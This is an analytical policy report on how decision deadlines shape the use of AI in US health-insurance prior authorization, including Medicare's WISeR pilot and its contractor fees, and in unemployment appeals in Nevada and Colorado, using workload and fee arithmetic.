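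Federal law overrides most state regulation of Medicare Advantage, so a state cannot shorten those plans' deadlines or easily regulate their use of AI. Federal law also limits what states can require of employers that pay their workers' medical bills themselves. *5 major companies pledge faster, electronic prior authorizations* (LaPointe, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and other employers have voluntarily promised faster electronic decisions in such plans.

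Some politicians want federal law to override state AI laws more broadly. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order does not repeal state laws, so insurers still have to comply with them unless a court or Congress intervenes. Congress was considering AI legislation again in May 2026, when the health policy organisation KFF published *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review*.

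### California's 48-hour bill

If a state shortens the deadline and also requires humans to make any denials, insurers need more reviewers. The April 2025 version of the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 512* (2025) would cut the limit for standard requests from five business days to 48 hours, and for urgent ones from 72 hours to 24, while keeping the ban on AI denials.

Doctors have long wanted these limits. The American Medical Association's *Fixing prior auth* calls for the same 48 and 24 hours. Gary Price, president of the Physicians Foundation, told Southwick's publication that even 72 hours "does not fit with medical practice" when a request is urgent.

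The bill's main provisions do not specify who would do the extra work. An insurer must have a medical director and use qualified people for denials, but the bill sets no number of reviewers or maximum caseload. It also includes no appropriation, which is less surprising than it would be for a public agency because private insurers can pay for reviewers out of premiums, though it is unclear whether they would.

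In the earlier example, cutting the limit from five working days to two would raise the number of reviewers the office needs from 22 to 27. If it kept 22, they would have to cut their average time per review from 15 minutes to about 12 during the surge, unless software approved more requests. A 48-hour limit can be shorter than two working days, because a request that is complete on Friday evening would be due on Sunday evening.

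The bill gives some protection against rushed decisions. Its deadline runs from when the insurer has received the information it reasonably needs, whereas the federal deadline runs from the request. An insurer still waiting for records, an expert's opinion or another examination can notify the doctor and patient and give an expected date. This allows more time for difficult cases, which benefit most from it. These provisions would not help an insurer facing a sudden rise in ordinary requests, and the state could fine the insurer for each deadline it missed.

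Because only clinicians may deny requests, the easiest lawful way for an insurer to save time is to let software approve more of them. This is much better for patients than automatic denial. But an insurer unwilling to approve more might have its clinicians sign denials in a hurry. California law prohibits this, but only an audit of individual reviews would reliably detect it.

### Real-time approvals

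Insurers have promised to approve more requests automatically. Southwick reports that in June 2025 they pledged to answer 80% of authorizations in real time by 2027. The industry's announcement was narrower, covering only approvals of electronic requests that arrive with all the necessary clinical documents. Insurers also promised to require authorization for fewer treatments.

AHIP (2025), the insurers' trade association, argues that prior authorization protects patients from unsafe or inappropriate care, and presents near real-time answers as a way to keep that protection with less frustration. Some of the industry's critics also want faster answers. Soumi Saha of Premier, a company that works with hospitals, said CMS had missed a chance to move insurers closer to real-time decisions.

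The case for automating approvals is fairly strong. If software wrongly approves a scan, the insurer pays for something unnecessary, and the patient may occasionally undergo a procedure that does no good. If it wrongly refuses the scan, the patient may go without a diagnosis. Approvals therefore need less human checking per case than denials.

Automatic approval could also leave more time for the remaining requests. Suppose software approves 80% of the 900 requests that reach the office in the earlier example. The 20 reviewers would then have 180 left to decide each day and could spend 46 minutes on each, about three times as long as before. But if managers kept the standard at 15 minutes, they would need only seven reviewers and could dismiss the other 13. The remaining requests would probably be harder than average, so 15 minutes might no longer be enough.

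Those 180 patients face a further risk, because a reviewer would know that the software had declined to approve their requests and might infer that the requests were weak. The experiments with AI advice suggest that people under time pressure are more likely to accept an answer they see before forming their own. An insurer could reduce the risk by telling reviewers only that a request needs a decision, and by mixing in some requests that the software would have approved.

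Doctors have reason to be sceptical. In a 2025 American Medical Association survey that Southwick cites, 61% worried that AI would increase denials. Vanneman notes that insurers made similar promises in 2018 and 2023, and the volume of prior authorization then rose. In the latest pledge, insurers also promise that clinicians will review denials, which AHIP describes as an existing norm. But no general standard requires a plan to disclose who reviewed a denial or what experience that person had.

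### What the published figures can show

The rule requires plans to publish figures on their decisions by 31 March each year. They must list the treatments that need authorization and report the percentages of requests they approved, denied, approved after appeal, and approved after an extension. They must also give the average and median time to a decision. The 2026 reports covered decisions made in 2025, before the new deadlines took effect, so they provide a baseline. The reports due in March 2027 will be the first to cover a full year under the seven-day limit.

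Even then, the figures can show only whether decisions became faster and whether plans denied more requests, not how many decisions software made or recommended, or how many minutes a person spent on each denial. A plan that hired more doctors and a plan that adopted batch denials could report the same average decision time.

The figures also combine all treatments. If a plan receives 100,000 requests a year and denies all 200 for one expensive therapy, those denials add only 0.2 percentage points to its overall denial rate. CMS decided against requiring figures for each service because of concerns about confidentiality, cost and inconsistent coding. The figures are also percentages without counts, so a plan that reverses 80% of appealed denials might have reversed four or 4,000. The 2026 drug proposal would require plans to publish counts for some measures.

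Older audits show that insurers made many bad decisions when they had more time. The health department's inspector general found that 115 large Medicaid plans denied more than two million of 17 million requests, about one in eight, and that 12 plans denied more than a quarter. Vanneman reports that an audit of one Pennsylvania plan found 76% of sampled denials improper, most often because of missing documentation. Healthcare Dive reports that, in a 2018 audit, Medicare Advantage plans were found to have reversed 75% of the denials that patients or doctors appealed.

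Most of these plans previously had up to 14 days to decide a standard request. The extra week did not ensure careful decisions, and restoring it probably would not either unless insurers also gave reviewers more time for each case.

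## Medicare's AI review pilot and its three-day deadline

Traditional Medicare, the part of the programme that the federal government runs, has seldom required prior authorization. On 1 January 2026 CMS began a six-year pilot that extends it to 13 services in six states. Private technology companies do the reviews, and CMS encourages them to use AI. They normally have three days to answer a request, less than half the time private Medicare plans now get for a standard one. CMS pays the companies a share of the money Medicare saves when they refuse a request.

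CMS calls the pilot the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model, or WISeR. CMS planned from the start to use AI against wasteful spending and set the three-day limit as part of that plan, so the pilot offers little evidence about whether deadlines lead institutions to adopt AI. It offers more evidence about how companies behave when they have a short deadline, software that can decide cases and a financial interest in the outcome.

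### The rules for doctors and contractors

Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington each have one contractor. The services under review include steroid injections for back pain, neck fusion surgery, implanted nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for wounds that will not heal. In 2024, more than 18,600 people in Washington used the listed services through traditional Medicare, according to *New Medicare Scheme Uses AI and New Prior Authorization Requirement*, a report from the office of Senator Maria Cantwell, who opposes the pilot.

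Under CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026), a doctor can request approval before the treatment. Alternatively, the doctor can treat the patient first, and the contractor will review the claim before Medicare pays it. Medicare's existing coverage rules apply either way. A doctor who asks first can get one of these responses, apart from a split decision on a request that covers several procedures:

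| Response | Must a clinician review it? | Fee for the contractor | What the doctor can do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval ("provisional affirmation") | No | None | Treat the patient within 120 days |
| Denial ("non-affirmation") | Yes | A share of the estimated saving | Resubmit, or treat the patient and appeal |
| Dismissal | No | None | Correct the problem and send a new request |

The limit falls to two days if waiting could endanger the patient's life, health or recovery. The guide sets no default decision for requests that pass the limit, so they stay open.

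After a denial, the doctor can resubmit the request any number of times and ask to discuss it with a reviewer with relevant specialist knowledge. But to appeal, the doctor must first provide the treatment and send Medicare a claim, which Medicare will reject, so someone has to risk paying for the treatment.

CMS states in its *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* that an appropriately licensed clinician must review every denial. The participant guide also lets contractors deny requests that contain technical errors or are otherwise insufficient, but it does not repeat the clinician requirement in that passage.

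### A fee for each denial

To calculate the fee for a denial, CMS starts from a regional benchmark, B. This is the average amount that Medicare recently paid in the area for an encounter involving the service. CMS then subtracts a discount, d, equal to the share of claims for the service that Medicare denied as medically unnecessary in that state in 2025. Medicare was already making those savings, so the contractor gets no credit for them. The contractor receives 25% of what remains, adjusted by a quality multiplier, q:

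fee = B × (1 − d) × 0.25 × q

Suppose the benchmark is $1,000 and the discount is 10%. That leaves $900, and 25% of $900 is $225. The multiplier depends on a quality score that covers both the speed and the accuracy of the contractor's decisions:

| Quality score | Multiplier | Fee |
|---|---|---|
| 85 to 100% | 100% | $225.00 |
| 60 to 84% | 95% | $213.75 |
| Below 60% | 90% | $202.50 |

Poor speed and poor accuracy together can therefore cost a contractor at most a tenth of its fee, or $22.50 in this example. The contractor could make up the loss by issuing about 11% more denials, if those denials were not overturned. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that obtained CMS's scoring guide by suing for the pilot's records, also criticises the penalty as small.

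CMS also applies the penalty late. It settles each quarter's fees at least 120 days after the quarter ends, to allow time for resubmissions, so a contractor that decided cases slowly in January 2026 would not have lost any of its fee for that before late July. CMS may pay half the projected amount sooner, without adjusting it for quality.

CMS has stronger sanctions. It can demand a corrective action plan, withhold or refuse payment, or remove a contractor from the pilot. Losing the contract would cost far more than 10%, so a contractor that expects CMS to use these powers has good reason to meet the deadline. The multiplier matters most for a contractor whose performance is poor but not bad enough for CMS to use these sanctions.

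### Why the deadline favours approval

Like insurers under California's law, a contractor with too few clinicians can catch up by letting software approve more requests, since only denials require a clinician. CMS wants "auto-approvals" wherever possible, according to a question-and-answer sheet on the pilot from Warren County, New Jersey.

About a month before the launch, Innovaccer, the contractor for Ohio, told CMS that its software was incomplete and not fully tested. It said it would approve every request until the software was ready, because CMS had refused to postpone the start and "auto-affirming is the only path available". The launch date forced that choice, rather than the three-day limit, but it still shows a company under time pressure taking the only shortcut the rules allowed.

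The fee gives the contractor the opposite incentive. Suppose a clinician's 15-minute review costs the contractor $40, and a denial that stands earns it $225. An automatic approval costs almost nothing and earns nothing. If the contractor has to review the request only once, then denying it is more profitable than approving it whenever the denial has more than an 18% chance of standing.

Resubmissions make refusing a request less attractive, because the contractor bears the cost of every review but can earn only one fee. If a doctor resubmitted a request five times, the contractor would spend $240 on six reviews, more than the fee. CMS counts this among its safeguards, but it works only if doctors keep resubmitting, and a small practice may not have the staff to do so. Howie reported in *Washington seniors face denied, delayed care under AI Medicare review program* (2026) that most people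 refused by private Medicare plans do not challenge the decision.

The two pressures probably affect different requests. If the documents plainly meet Medicare's criteria, a denial is unlikely to survive a resubmission, so it makes sense to approve the request quickly. The fee matters more for doubtful requests, which take the most reading and are easier to defend denying. If a contractor hires few clinicians, the deadline leaves them less time for each of these requests, and the fee gives managers little reason to object if the clinicians sign denials quickly.

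A contractor can also dismiss a request without medical review. Many reasons for dismissal are sensible, such as a missing Medicare number or a patient who belongs to a private plan. But a contractor short of time could dismiss requests over small errors to avoid reviewing them, and those requests would not appear among its denials. It may also dismiss a duplicate sent before it has decided the first request, so a doctor who hears nothing for two weeks and tries again could receive a dismissal while the original request is still waiting.

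Contractors earn no fee for dismissals, so they would overuse them only to save work or look punctual. The effect of dismissals on a contractor's quality score depends on how CMS counts them, which the participant guide leaves to a separate document.

### Late letters and long waits

Most of what is known about the first three months comes from EFF's lawsuit. The group published about 1,000 pages of records in September 2026, and Cohen and Guariglia announced over 800 more in *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment* (2026). Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* describes letters from the later batch in which CMS confronted four of the six contractors.

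On 6 February, CMS told Genzeon, the New Jersey contractor, that 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some for as long as 23 days. Genzeon took responsibility and said it had fixed most of the causes. Without the total number of requests, it is hard to tell whether 459 was a large share of its work.

CMS learned in late February that Zyter, the pilot's contractor in Arizona, had sent no decision letters to doctors or patients. Zyter replied that it had joined the pilot about a month after the other contractors and had been rushed. It said that the faults were technical and had not affected clinical review, and that it was meeting the deadlines by 28 February, the day after CMS wrote to it.

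Innovaccer's online portal was due to open on 5 January. CMS extended the deadline to 5 February, but the portal still wasn't working then. On 20 February, CMS demanded a corrective action plan and threatened to withhold payments. In March, doctors in Ohio complained of waiting weeks for answers. If Innovaccer was still approving every request, medical review can't have caused those waits.

In Washington, the contractor is Virtix Health. The University of Washington's hospitals reported in April that approvals took 15 to 20 days, compared with one day for urgent requests and three for standard ones before the pilot. The earlier figures may describe a different kind of check, because traditional Medicare had not required approval for most of these services. During the pilot, urgent and standard requests took equally long, so the two-day limit for urgent cases seems to have made no difference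 at those hospitals.

A survey of 16 Washington hospitals found that procedures which used to take about two weeks were taking four to eight. These figures may include scheduling, because the senator's report describes them in one place as the time to get approval and in another as the time to complete the procedure. The hospitals also had an interest in criticising the pilot, but their account is broadly credible because a surgical practice in Richland separately told The Spokesman-Review that it had waited up to two or three weeks for decisions.

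In one patient's case, a late decision and a mistaken one both delayed approval. Michael Edgerly, a 78-year-old former mailman with severe back pain, was denied a steroid injection on 4 March and approved for it on 30 March. According to the senator's report, the approval came more than seven weeks after the first application, so he must have waited at least 23 days for the denial and another 26 days for its reversal. Meeting the three-day deadline would have saved him about three weeks, but he would still have had to get the denial reversed.

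By July, CMS had ordered Virtix to produce a corrective action plan for missing the 72-hour limit. The finding concerned the company's operations, not the accuracy of its AI, according to the law firm Parker Poe's alert *CMS Enforcement Action Heightens Scrutiny of AI-Assisted Medicare Reviews* (2026). The firm concluded that AI may speed up parts of a review but cannot make up for weak staffing or broken systems.

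That conclusion fits the letters to the contractors. The earlier workload formula covers only the time people spend judging cases, but a decision also has to reach the doctor. Faster software does not help if the portal is down, the letter is blank or nobody has sent it. At Virtix, only the employee who had submitted a request could follow it online, so a hospital could lose track of a case when that person was off sick.

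### When the clock stops

Virtix Health disputes that the delays have continued. In *Advancing Appropriate Care Under the WISeR Model*, it reports that its average turnaround peaked at 8.97 days in the first weeks and fell to 0.51 days by week 11, in mid-March. It says a separate company then takes another 48 to 72 hours to issue a tracking number, and that it has no control over this step. Medicare will not pay the claim without that number.

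Virtix's figures therefore cover only the time until it makes its decision, while the doctor waits until the decision and the tracking number arrive. The doctor's wait can also start before the three-day period does. If the doctor sends the request to Medicare's regional claims contractor, that contractor has to forward it, and the three days begin only when the WISeR contractor receives it.

Suppose a doctor sends a request on a Monday and the claims contractor forwards it on Tuesday. The WISeR contractor decides on Friday, and the tracking number arrives the following Monday. The doctor has waited a week, but the WISeR contractor can report that it took three days.

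CMS's guide does not fully support either reading. It tells contractors to issue the decision to the doctor and post it in their portal within three days, even if the tracking number is missing. A decision that stays in a contractor's internal system would not meet this requirement. But the guide also requires every decision letter to include the tracking number, so a contractor without one cannot send a complete letter on time.

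In CMS's design, the WISeR contractor notifies the claims contractor as soon as a request arrives, and the tracking number is ready 24 to 36 hours later, while the review is still going on. According to Virtix, however, the claims contractor assigns the number only after the decision. Assigning it during the review would shorten the doctor's wait by up to three days without giving the reviewer less time.

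The tracking number also doesn't account for the hospitals' figures. Adding three days to the average of 0.51 gives about three and a half days, but a month later the hospitals reported 15 to 20. The hospitals might have included resubmissions or older cases. A small share of requests could also have been very slow without raising the average much. If software approved 95% of requests within minutes and the other 5% took ten days, the average would still be about half a day. The slow requests would probably be the ones that went to a clinician.

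CMS's corrective order came more than three months after week 11. The order may have concerned the early weeks, or CMS may have measured turnaround differently. Publishing the share of requests that took longer than three days, measured from when the doctor submitted the request to when the doctor received the decision, would settle most of the disagreement.

### What the denial figures leave open

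According to EFF, two contractors denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and Virtix denied more than it approved. In March, CMS told Virtix that its denial patterns raised questions about whether it was following the pilot's guidance. CMS also cited complaints about blank or incomplete decision letters. A doctor who receives a blank letter does not know what to correct, so the right to resubmit is much less useful.

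A high denial rate has several possible causes. Virtix says that most denials result from incomplete documents, which is plausible in the first months of a new paperwork requirement. CMS also picked these services because it suspected that many of their uses were wasteful. A company that earned money from denials and applied the rules too harshly would also produce a high denial rate.

Some Washington doctors doubt that clinicians really review the denials. Jeb Shepard of the state medical association told Howie that these doctors think a trained physician would never have made some of them. Their doubts are a reason to investigate, but they don't prove that the review is in name only, because a clinician can read the whole file and still make a mistake or apply a Medicare rule that the treating doctor considers wrong.

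The number of denials does not prove it either. At 15 minutes each, 20,000 reviews take 5,000 hours, which about a dozen clinicians could complete in three months by reviewing cases for seven hours a day. Two companies could easily employ that many. But the number they did employ matters, because three clinicians would have had less than four minutes per denial.

The evidence against Cigna was stronger because ProPublica had an average time per denial. For WISeR, the public evidence so far shows that contractors missed deadlines and that CMS questioned some denials, but not that clinicians signed denials without reading them. Logs of how long each file was open would help show whether they did, as would a count of how often clinicians approved requests that the software had declined to approve. If they almost never did, they were probably deferring to the software.

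### The government's defence

Federal officials argue that prior authorization can reduce fraud and contain costs, as Tahir reported in *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (2026). CMS has cited an estimate that waste makes up about a quarter of American health spending. Some of the listed treatments carry real risks, so refusing an unnecessary operation can protect the patient as well as save money.

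CMS also argues that its rules discourage wrongful denials. It audits contractors' decisions, and it withholds or takes back the fee if a doctor or patient wins an appeal. Virtix says that its AI can only approve requests and that a physician reviews each denial. In principle, this limits the software to decisions where its mistakes harm patients least. But taking back fees after appeals does little to deter wrongful denials if few doctors will provide the treatment without knowing that Medicare will pay.

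As another safeguard, since July 2026 doctors who have submitted at least ten requests, with at least 90% approved, can skip the reviews for a year or more. This reduces the caseload without making any review shorter. But contractors earn no fees from exempt doctors, and the contractors' own decisions determine who qualifies. For a doctor with ten requests, two denials are enough to lose the exemption. CMS lets contractors lower the threshold but not raise it.

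Researchers from Brown University and the University of Minnesota found that the pilot led to an immediate and significant drop in use of the listed services, according to the Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026). The drop could be a sign of success for CMS, or it could mean that doctors gave up on useful treatments because of the paperwork. To tell which, the researchers would need to know what happened to the patients who went without treatment.

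### Congress in December 2026

In May, GAO found that CMS should have submitted the WISeR pilot to Congress before starting it, and that CMS's launch document "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over some Medicare claims to the companies. GAO's finding allowed Democrats to force a vote on repeal, but on 16 July the Senate refused to take up the resolution, 46 to 50. *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot* (Olsen, 2026) reports that the vote followed party lines.

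Some Republicans also oppose the pilot. In June the Republican-led House Appropriations Committee backed a ban on spending federal money on it. The vote was unanimous, according to *CMS Slaps Its Own A.I. Contractor in Controversial WISeR Program*, published by HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of the insurance industry. More than 60 members of Congress separately asked CMS to wind the pilot down by the end of 2026. In June, Democrats concerned that the pilot was delaying care also asked CMS for more data on it, according to Olsen's *Democrats push for more data on Medicare AI prior authorization pilot* (2026).

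The spending bill stalled, and Congress passed a temporary funding law that left WISeR running. That law expires on 11 December 2026, so opponents could try to add the ban to whatever replaces it. Democrats take control of both chambers on 3 January. They could then bring back the repeal, but it would need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

CMS has said it may add more companies, regions and services. A planning document from June 2025 listed air ambulance transport, cancer treatment and MRI scans as possibilities, and noted that some additions would need faster decisions. A two-day limit would be too long for an air ambulance, so CMS would have to set a much shorter one, and contractors could lawfully deny requests only if they had clinicians on duty around the clock.

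## Unemployment benefits: Nevada's AI-drafted rulings and Colorado's trial

Federal timeliness standards for unemployment insurance allow American states to decide some claims late. During the COVID-19 pandemic, states as a group missed even these standards by a wide margin. Nevada responded by buying software that drafts rulings on appeals. Colorado let researchers test a more modest tool in a randomised trial, which recorded how much adjudicators changed the AI's drafts when they had time to read them.

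### The federal standards

After a worker claims benefits, the former employer can dispute the claim, and a state adjudicator decides whether the worker qualifies. Either side can appeal and get a hearing, which in Nevada takes place before an official called a referee. The Department of Labor sets standards for each stage:

| Stage | Share of cases | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| First payment, claim within one state | 87% | 14 or 21 days |
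| First payment, claim within one state | 93% | 35 days |
| First payment, claim across state lines | 70% | 14 or 21 days |
| First payment, claim across state lines | 78% | 35 days |
| Decision on an eligibility question | 80% | 21 days |
| First appeal | 60% | 30 days |
| First appeal | 80% | 45 days |

The payment figures come from the federal regulation, as reproduced by FindLaw, a legal reference site. States that require an unpaid waiting week have 14 days from the end of the first week for which they owe benefits, and other states have 21. The standard for eligibility questions appears in *UI PERFORMS Core Measures*, a Labor Department list that also includes quality scores, so states can't satisfy the measures through speed alone.

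eCFR's *Standard for Appeals Promptness* (1972) followed a Supreme Court case about delays in paying unemployed workers. It requires states to decide appeals as promptly as is feasible but allows complex cases to take longer. The time is measured from the date of the appeal, so it includes the wait for a hearing.

A state that misses these targets faces consequences slowly, and the claimant does not automatically win or get paid. FindLaw's *Enforcement of the standard* (2025) lists seven steps the Labor Department can take over late first payments, from informal talks with state officials to sending federal experts to help. If those fail, the department can give the state formal notice and a hearing, and can eventually stop the state's federal grants. That threat is hard to carry out against an overwhelmed agency, because losing the grant would leave it with less money for staff. For appeals,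 each state must also submit a plan every December showing how it will meet the percentages.

*Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) cites Labor Department data showing that the share of unemployment payments made on time fell from 90% to 52% in the pandemic. Some of the same researchers had earlier described a fall from 97% to below 60%, and the figures may differ because they used different dates or a different time limit. In both accounts, states fell from above the 87% standard to far below it. In the first year of the pandemic, 46 million Americans relied on these benefits.

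### Nevada's backlog and Google's software

The shutdown hit Nevada especially hard because so many of its people work in hospitality and entertainment. Weekly claims rose from about 20,000 to 200,000, according to Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals*. By 2023, more than 40,000 appeals were waiting at the state's Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation (DETR). Carl Stanfield, its head of technology, told Route Fifty that the problem was not simply a matter of manpower, because referees need specialised knowledge of the law. DETR therefore could not easily increase the reviewer time available (C in the earlier workload formula), even with the money.

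A rough calculation shows why software looked attractive. Stanfield said in 2024 that referees took an average of three hours to review a hearing and write a ruling, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada agencies eye artificial intelligence to speed jobless claims, DMV queries*. If the hearing takes another hour, 40,000 appeals require 160,000 hours of work, or a year's work for about 94 referees at 1,700 hours each. If software reduced the three hours to half an hour of checking, about 35 referees could do it.

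But most of the backlog disappeared while DETR was still negotiating for the software and testing it:

| Date | Appeals waiting | Progress of the AI tool |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | More than 40,000 | DETR begins talks with Google |
| Mid-2024 | More than 10,000 | Contract awaits approval |
| September 2024 | Fewer than 5,000 | State has approved the contract |
| May 2025 | "Pretty much caught up" | DETR has yet to launch the tool |
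| March 2026 | Pandemic backlog has subsided | Launch due within weeks |

The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* reported in March 2026 that the tool was still weeks from launch and that DETR had been testing it on old appeals. DETR must therefore have cleared most of the backlog without it. Route Fifty's May 2025 article had described the tool as if referees were already using it and said it had made the process four times faster.

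Caseload pressure is a good explanation for DETR's interest in AI in 2023, but a weaker one for its launch of the tool in 2026. On the same assumptions as before, about 12 referees could handle 5,000 appeals in a year. Another reason, according to Stanfield, was that the state did not want to be "caught flat footed again" by a sudden rise in claims. This is sensible, since software costs little while idle. In a description published by NASCIO (2025), an association of state technology officials, Nevada also said the tool would make rulings more consistent and give referees more time for legal analysis.

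The vendor may have mattered too. DETR's director, Christopher Sewell, told the technology site Gizmodo that the talks began during a sales call with Google. By the time the backlog had shrunk, the state had a contract and had worked on the project for months. However, DETR did abandon a separate plan to use AI for invoices when the technology disappointed.

Michigan's fraud-detection system fits the deadline explanation even less well. The state introduced it in 2013, and it falsely accused more than 20,000 people of fraud, according to Magesh and colleagues. Such accusations can create more disputes for staff to settle, but they can also stop payments and bring in repayments and fines. Fraud control therefore explains the system better than the timeliness standards do, and the prospect of saving money probably does too.

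### Getting to 90% accuracy

Nevada approved the $1,383,838 contract in August 2024, according to TechSpot's *Nevada will use Google's AI to help decide if people should receive unemployment benefits*. By March 2026 the project's total price had reached $2.6 million, and the state had spent about $1.1 million of that.

The tool uses a transcript of the video hearing and the documents in the case. It searches a database of Nevada unemployment law and earlier appeals, then drafts a ruling that approves, denies or modifies the claim. The referee checks the draft and signs it, or revises it if it is wrong. This is just short of letting software decide, because the draft contains the outcome as well as the reasons.

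In tests, the tool sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law and failed to gather information from all the documents. Sewell said DETR had fixed both problems, but that teaching the software to make accurate rulings was "taking a lot longer than we thought". DETR had hoped to start using it in 2024. The shrinking backlog may have made it easier to keep testing, since another year and a half would have been harder to spend with 40,000 people waiting. By contrast, Innovaccer, the Medicare contractor in Ohio, had to start on a fixed date with unfinished software.

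The contract required the tool to make decisions that state workers judged correct 90% of the time, and DETR wanted the actual rate to be slightly higher. At 90%, referees would receive 100 wrong drafts per 1,000 appeals. If they checked half the drafts properly and signed the rest after a glance, they could issue about 50 wrong rulings, which might still be fewer than they would issue without the tool. Amy Perez, who oversaw unemployment modernisation in Colorado and at the Labor Department, told Gizmodo that agencies should use such tools only if they are at least as good as a person.

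According to Gizmodo's *Google's AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits*, a Nevada court cannot replace a referee's judgement on questions of fact with its own. So if the software made up a witness statement and the referee signed the ruling, the claimant might be unable to get the mistake reversed in court. A wrong legal citation should be easier to challenge.

### When an AI draft saves time

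DETR says the tool can produce a ruling in five minutes. In March 2026, a spokesperson said human review could add 10 to 30 minutes. Without AI, the work takes from 10 minutes to several hours, and Stanfield said a case with several witnesses could take up to a day.

The five minutes can be left out of the calculation, because the referee can do other work while the software runs. What matters is the length of the review:

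| Referee's time without AI | Time saved with a 10-minute review | Time saved with a 30-minute review |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | None | 20 minutes lost |
| 15 minutes | 5 minutes | 15 minutes lost |
| 30 minutes | 20 minutes | None |
| 3 hours | 2 hours 50 minutes | 2 hours 30 minutes |
| 8 hours | 7 hours 50 minutes | 7 hours 30 minutes |

To make a 10-minute ruling four times faster, a referee would have to review the draft in two and a half minutes. That is too little time to check the facts and the law, so the review would be nominal. In 2025 Stanfield expected referees to spend only three to five minutes checking each draft. DETR's later estimate of 10 to 30 minutes is more believable, but it removes most of the promised time saving on simple cases, and even a 10-minute review saves nothing on the simplest rulings.

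Morgan Shah of Nevada Legal Services, which represents claimants, told Gizmodo that the time savings would happen only "if the review is very cursory". She is right about short rulings, but for a ruling that would otherwise take three hours, a referee could spend an hour on the review and still save two.

Half an hour may not be enough to check a long case. Stanfield said hearings can last five hours. At 150 words a minute, a five-hour hearing produces a 45,000-word transcript, which takes three hours to read at 250 words a minute. A referee who finishes in 30 minutes has to rely on memory, notes and a few passages of the transcript.

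Referees have two advantages over a health insurer's reviewer, who may know a patient only from the file. They have heard the witnesses, so they may notice when a draft misstates the testimony. They may also have made up their minds before they see the AI's recommendation, and the laboratory experiments suggest this reduces deference to it. Both advantages are greatest if the draft arrives soon after the hearing. DETR could strengthen the second advantage by asking referees to record their preferred outcome before opening the draft.

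DETR could also restrict the tool to longer cases and keep most of the time savings. Suppose a referee has six rulings that take 15 minutes each and two that take four hours each. Without AI, the work takes nine and a half hours. If the referee instead spends 10 minutes reviewing each short AI draft and 30 minutes reviewing each long one, the work takes two hours. The two long rulings account for seven of the seven and a half hours saved. The referee could write the short rulings without AI, spend a full hour reviewing each long draft, and still save six hours.

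The federal standard gives DETR a different incentive, because the quickest way to reach an 80% target is to finish simple cases, where careful use of the tool saves the least time. Saving time on long rulings can still help indirectly by letting referees hold more hearings, but managers who want quick results may be tempted to shorten reviews of simple rulings.

### Pressure to sign

Sewell told Gizmodo that DETR will investigate the discrepancy when a referee disagrees with the tool. This should help the agency find faults in the software, but it also draws attention to the referee who disagreed. If managers treat investigations as a nuisance, referees will have a reason to accept a doubtful draft even when they have time to correct it.

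Bryan Driscoll, a human resources consultant, made a related argument in *Wrong answers, faster*, an opinion column in The Nevada Independent. He wrote that a referee who keeps rejecting drafts will look like a bottleneck in a process designed for speed and publicly championed by the agency's director. Driscoll was predicting how referees would behave and had no evidence from the tool's use. His argument is still plausible, because an office can easily count the rulings a referee issues but may never learn that the referee signed a draft that should have been rejected.

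State senator Skip Daly expects reliance on the AI to grow with experience. "You get used to it, and then you get comfortable with it," he told The Nevada Independent. A governance committee was due to meet weekly while DETR adjusted the software but only quarterly after launch. If referees become less careful over time, the committee might be slow to notice unless DETR tracks their reviews between meetings.

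### Nevada since the launch

DETR had begun using the tool by late summer, according to Nevada Current's *Nevada lawmakers propose oversight for state, local agencies using AI* (2026). Public reports have not given figures for its accuracy, the length of reviews or how often referees change the outcome. State senator Dina Neal said there had been no review of failures or possible automation bias. She wants the state to find out how many errors occurred because a person failed to step in.

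Senator Edgar Flores, who chairs the legislature's interim government affairs committee, said lawmakers had heard of people who were denied benefits and could not reach a person during the appeals process. This is a serious complaint, but it doesn't show that the drafting tool caused the problem. According to DETR, a referee still holds the hearing, so the cause may be something else, such as how claimants contact the agency.

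On 27 August the committee approved a proposal for a bill on AI transparency and bias in automated decisions. The legislature will consider the bill after its session begins on 1 February 2027. Neal has also objected that claimants do not have to consent before the tool processes their appeals. She said she will ask for an audit if agencies tell lawmakers that everything is fine.

As with Medicare's pilot, an audit could look at review times and how often people disagreed with the software. Experienced referees should also re-decide a sample of appeals without seeing the AI's drafts, because a low rate of disagreement could simply mean that the software was usually right.

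### Colorado's tool for asking questions

Colorado's trial provides some of the measurements missing in Nevada. Magesh and colleagues worked with the state and the Labor Department on a tool that helps adjudicators write follow-up questions. If a worker says she quit over safety and her employer says she simply left, the adjudicator has to ask both sides for details, which can take weeks. Many adjudicators kept their own lists of standard questions, which they copied into each case and edited.

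The tool first suggests topics, such as the employer's response to a safety complaint. The adjudicator chooses among them and can add instructions. The tool then drafts questions, which the adjudicator can edit, delete or add to. It does not recommend whether to grant benefits. A poor question may waste a claimant's time or miss something important, but it does less direct harm than a wrong ruling.

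Eight adjudicators worked on 200 past claims from people who had quit their jobs. Each claim went to four of them, two with the AI and two without. They worked on 10 claims a week and used the tool in alternate weeks, so the researchers could compare the same person's work with and without it. The researchers collected 788 drafts. Six quality reviewers and senior managers then compared pairs of drafts for the same claim without knowing who or what had written them.

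The AI saved an average of four seconds per draft, a difference that chance could easily explain. It sped up some simple cases, but in complex cases the time adjudicators spent editing cancelled out the time saved on writing. Their questionnaires grew slightly, from an average of 3.8 questions to 4.3. In 750 comparisons, the reviewers had no clear preference between drafts written with and without the AI.

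All eight adjudicators nevertheless called the tool useful, and half thought it saved them time. An agency that relied on a staff survey would have thought much better of the tool than the timings justified. In the demonstrations the researchers saw, vendors focused almost entirely on speed and paid little attention to the quality of decisions.

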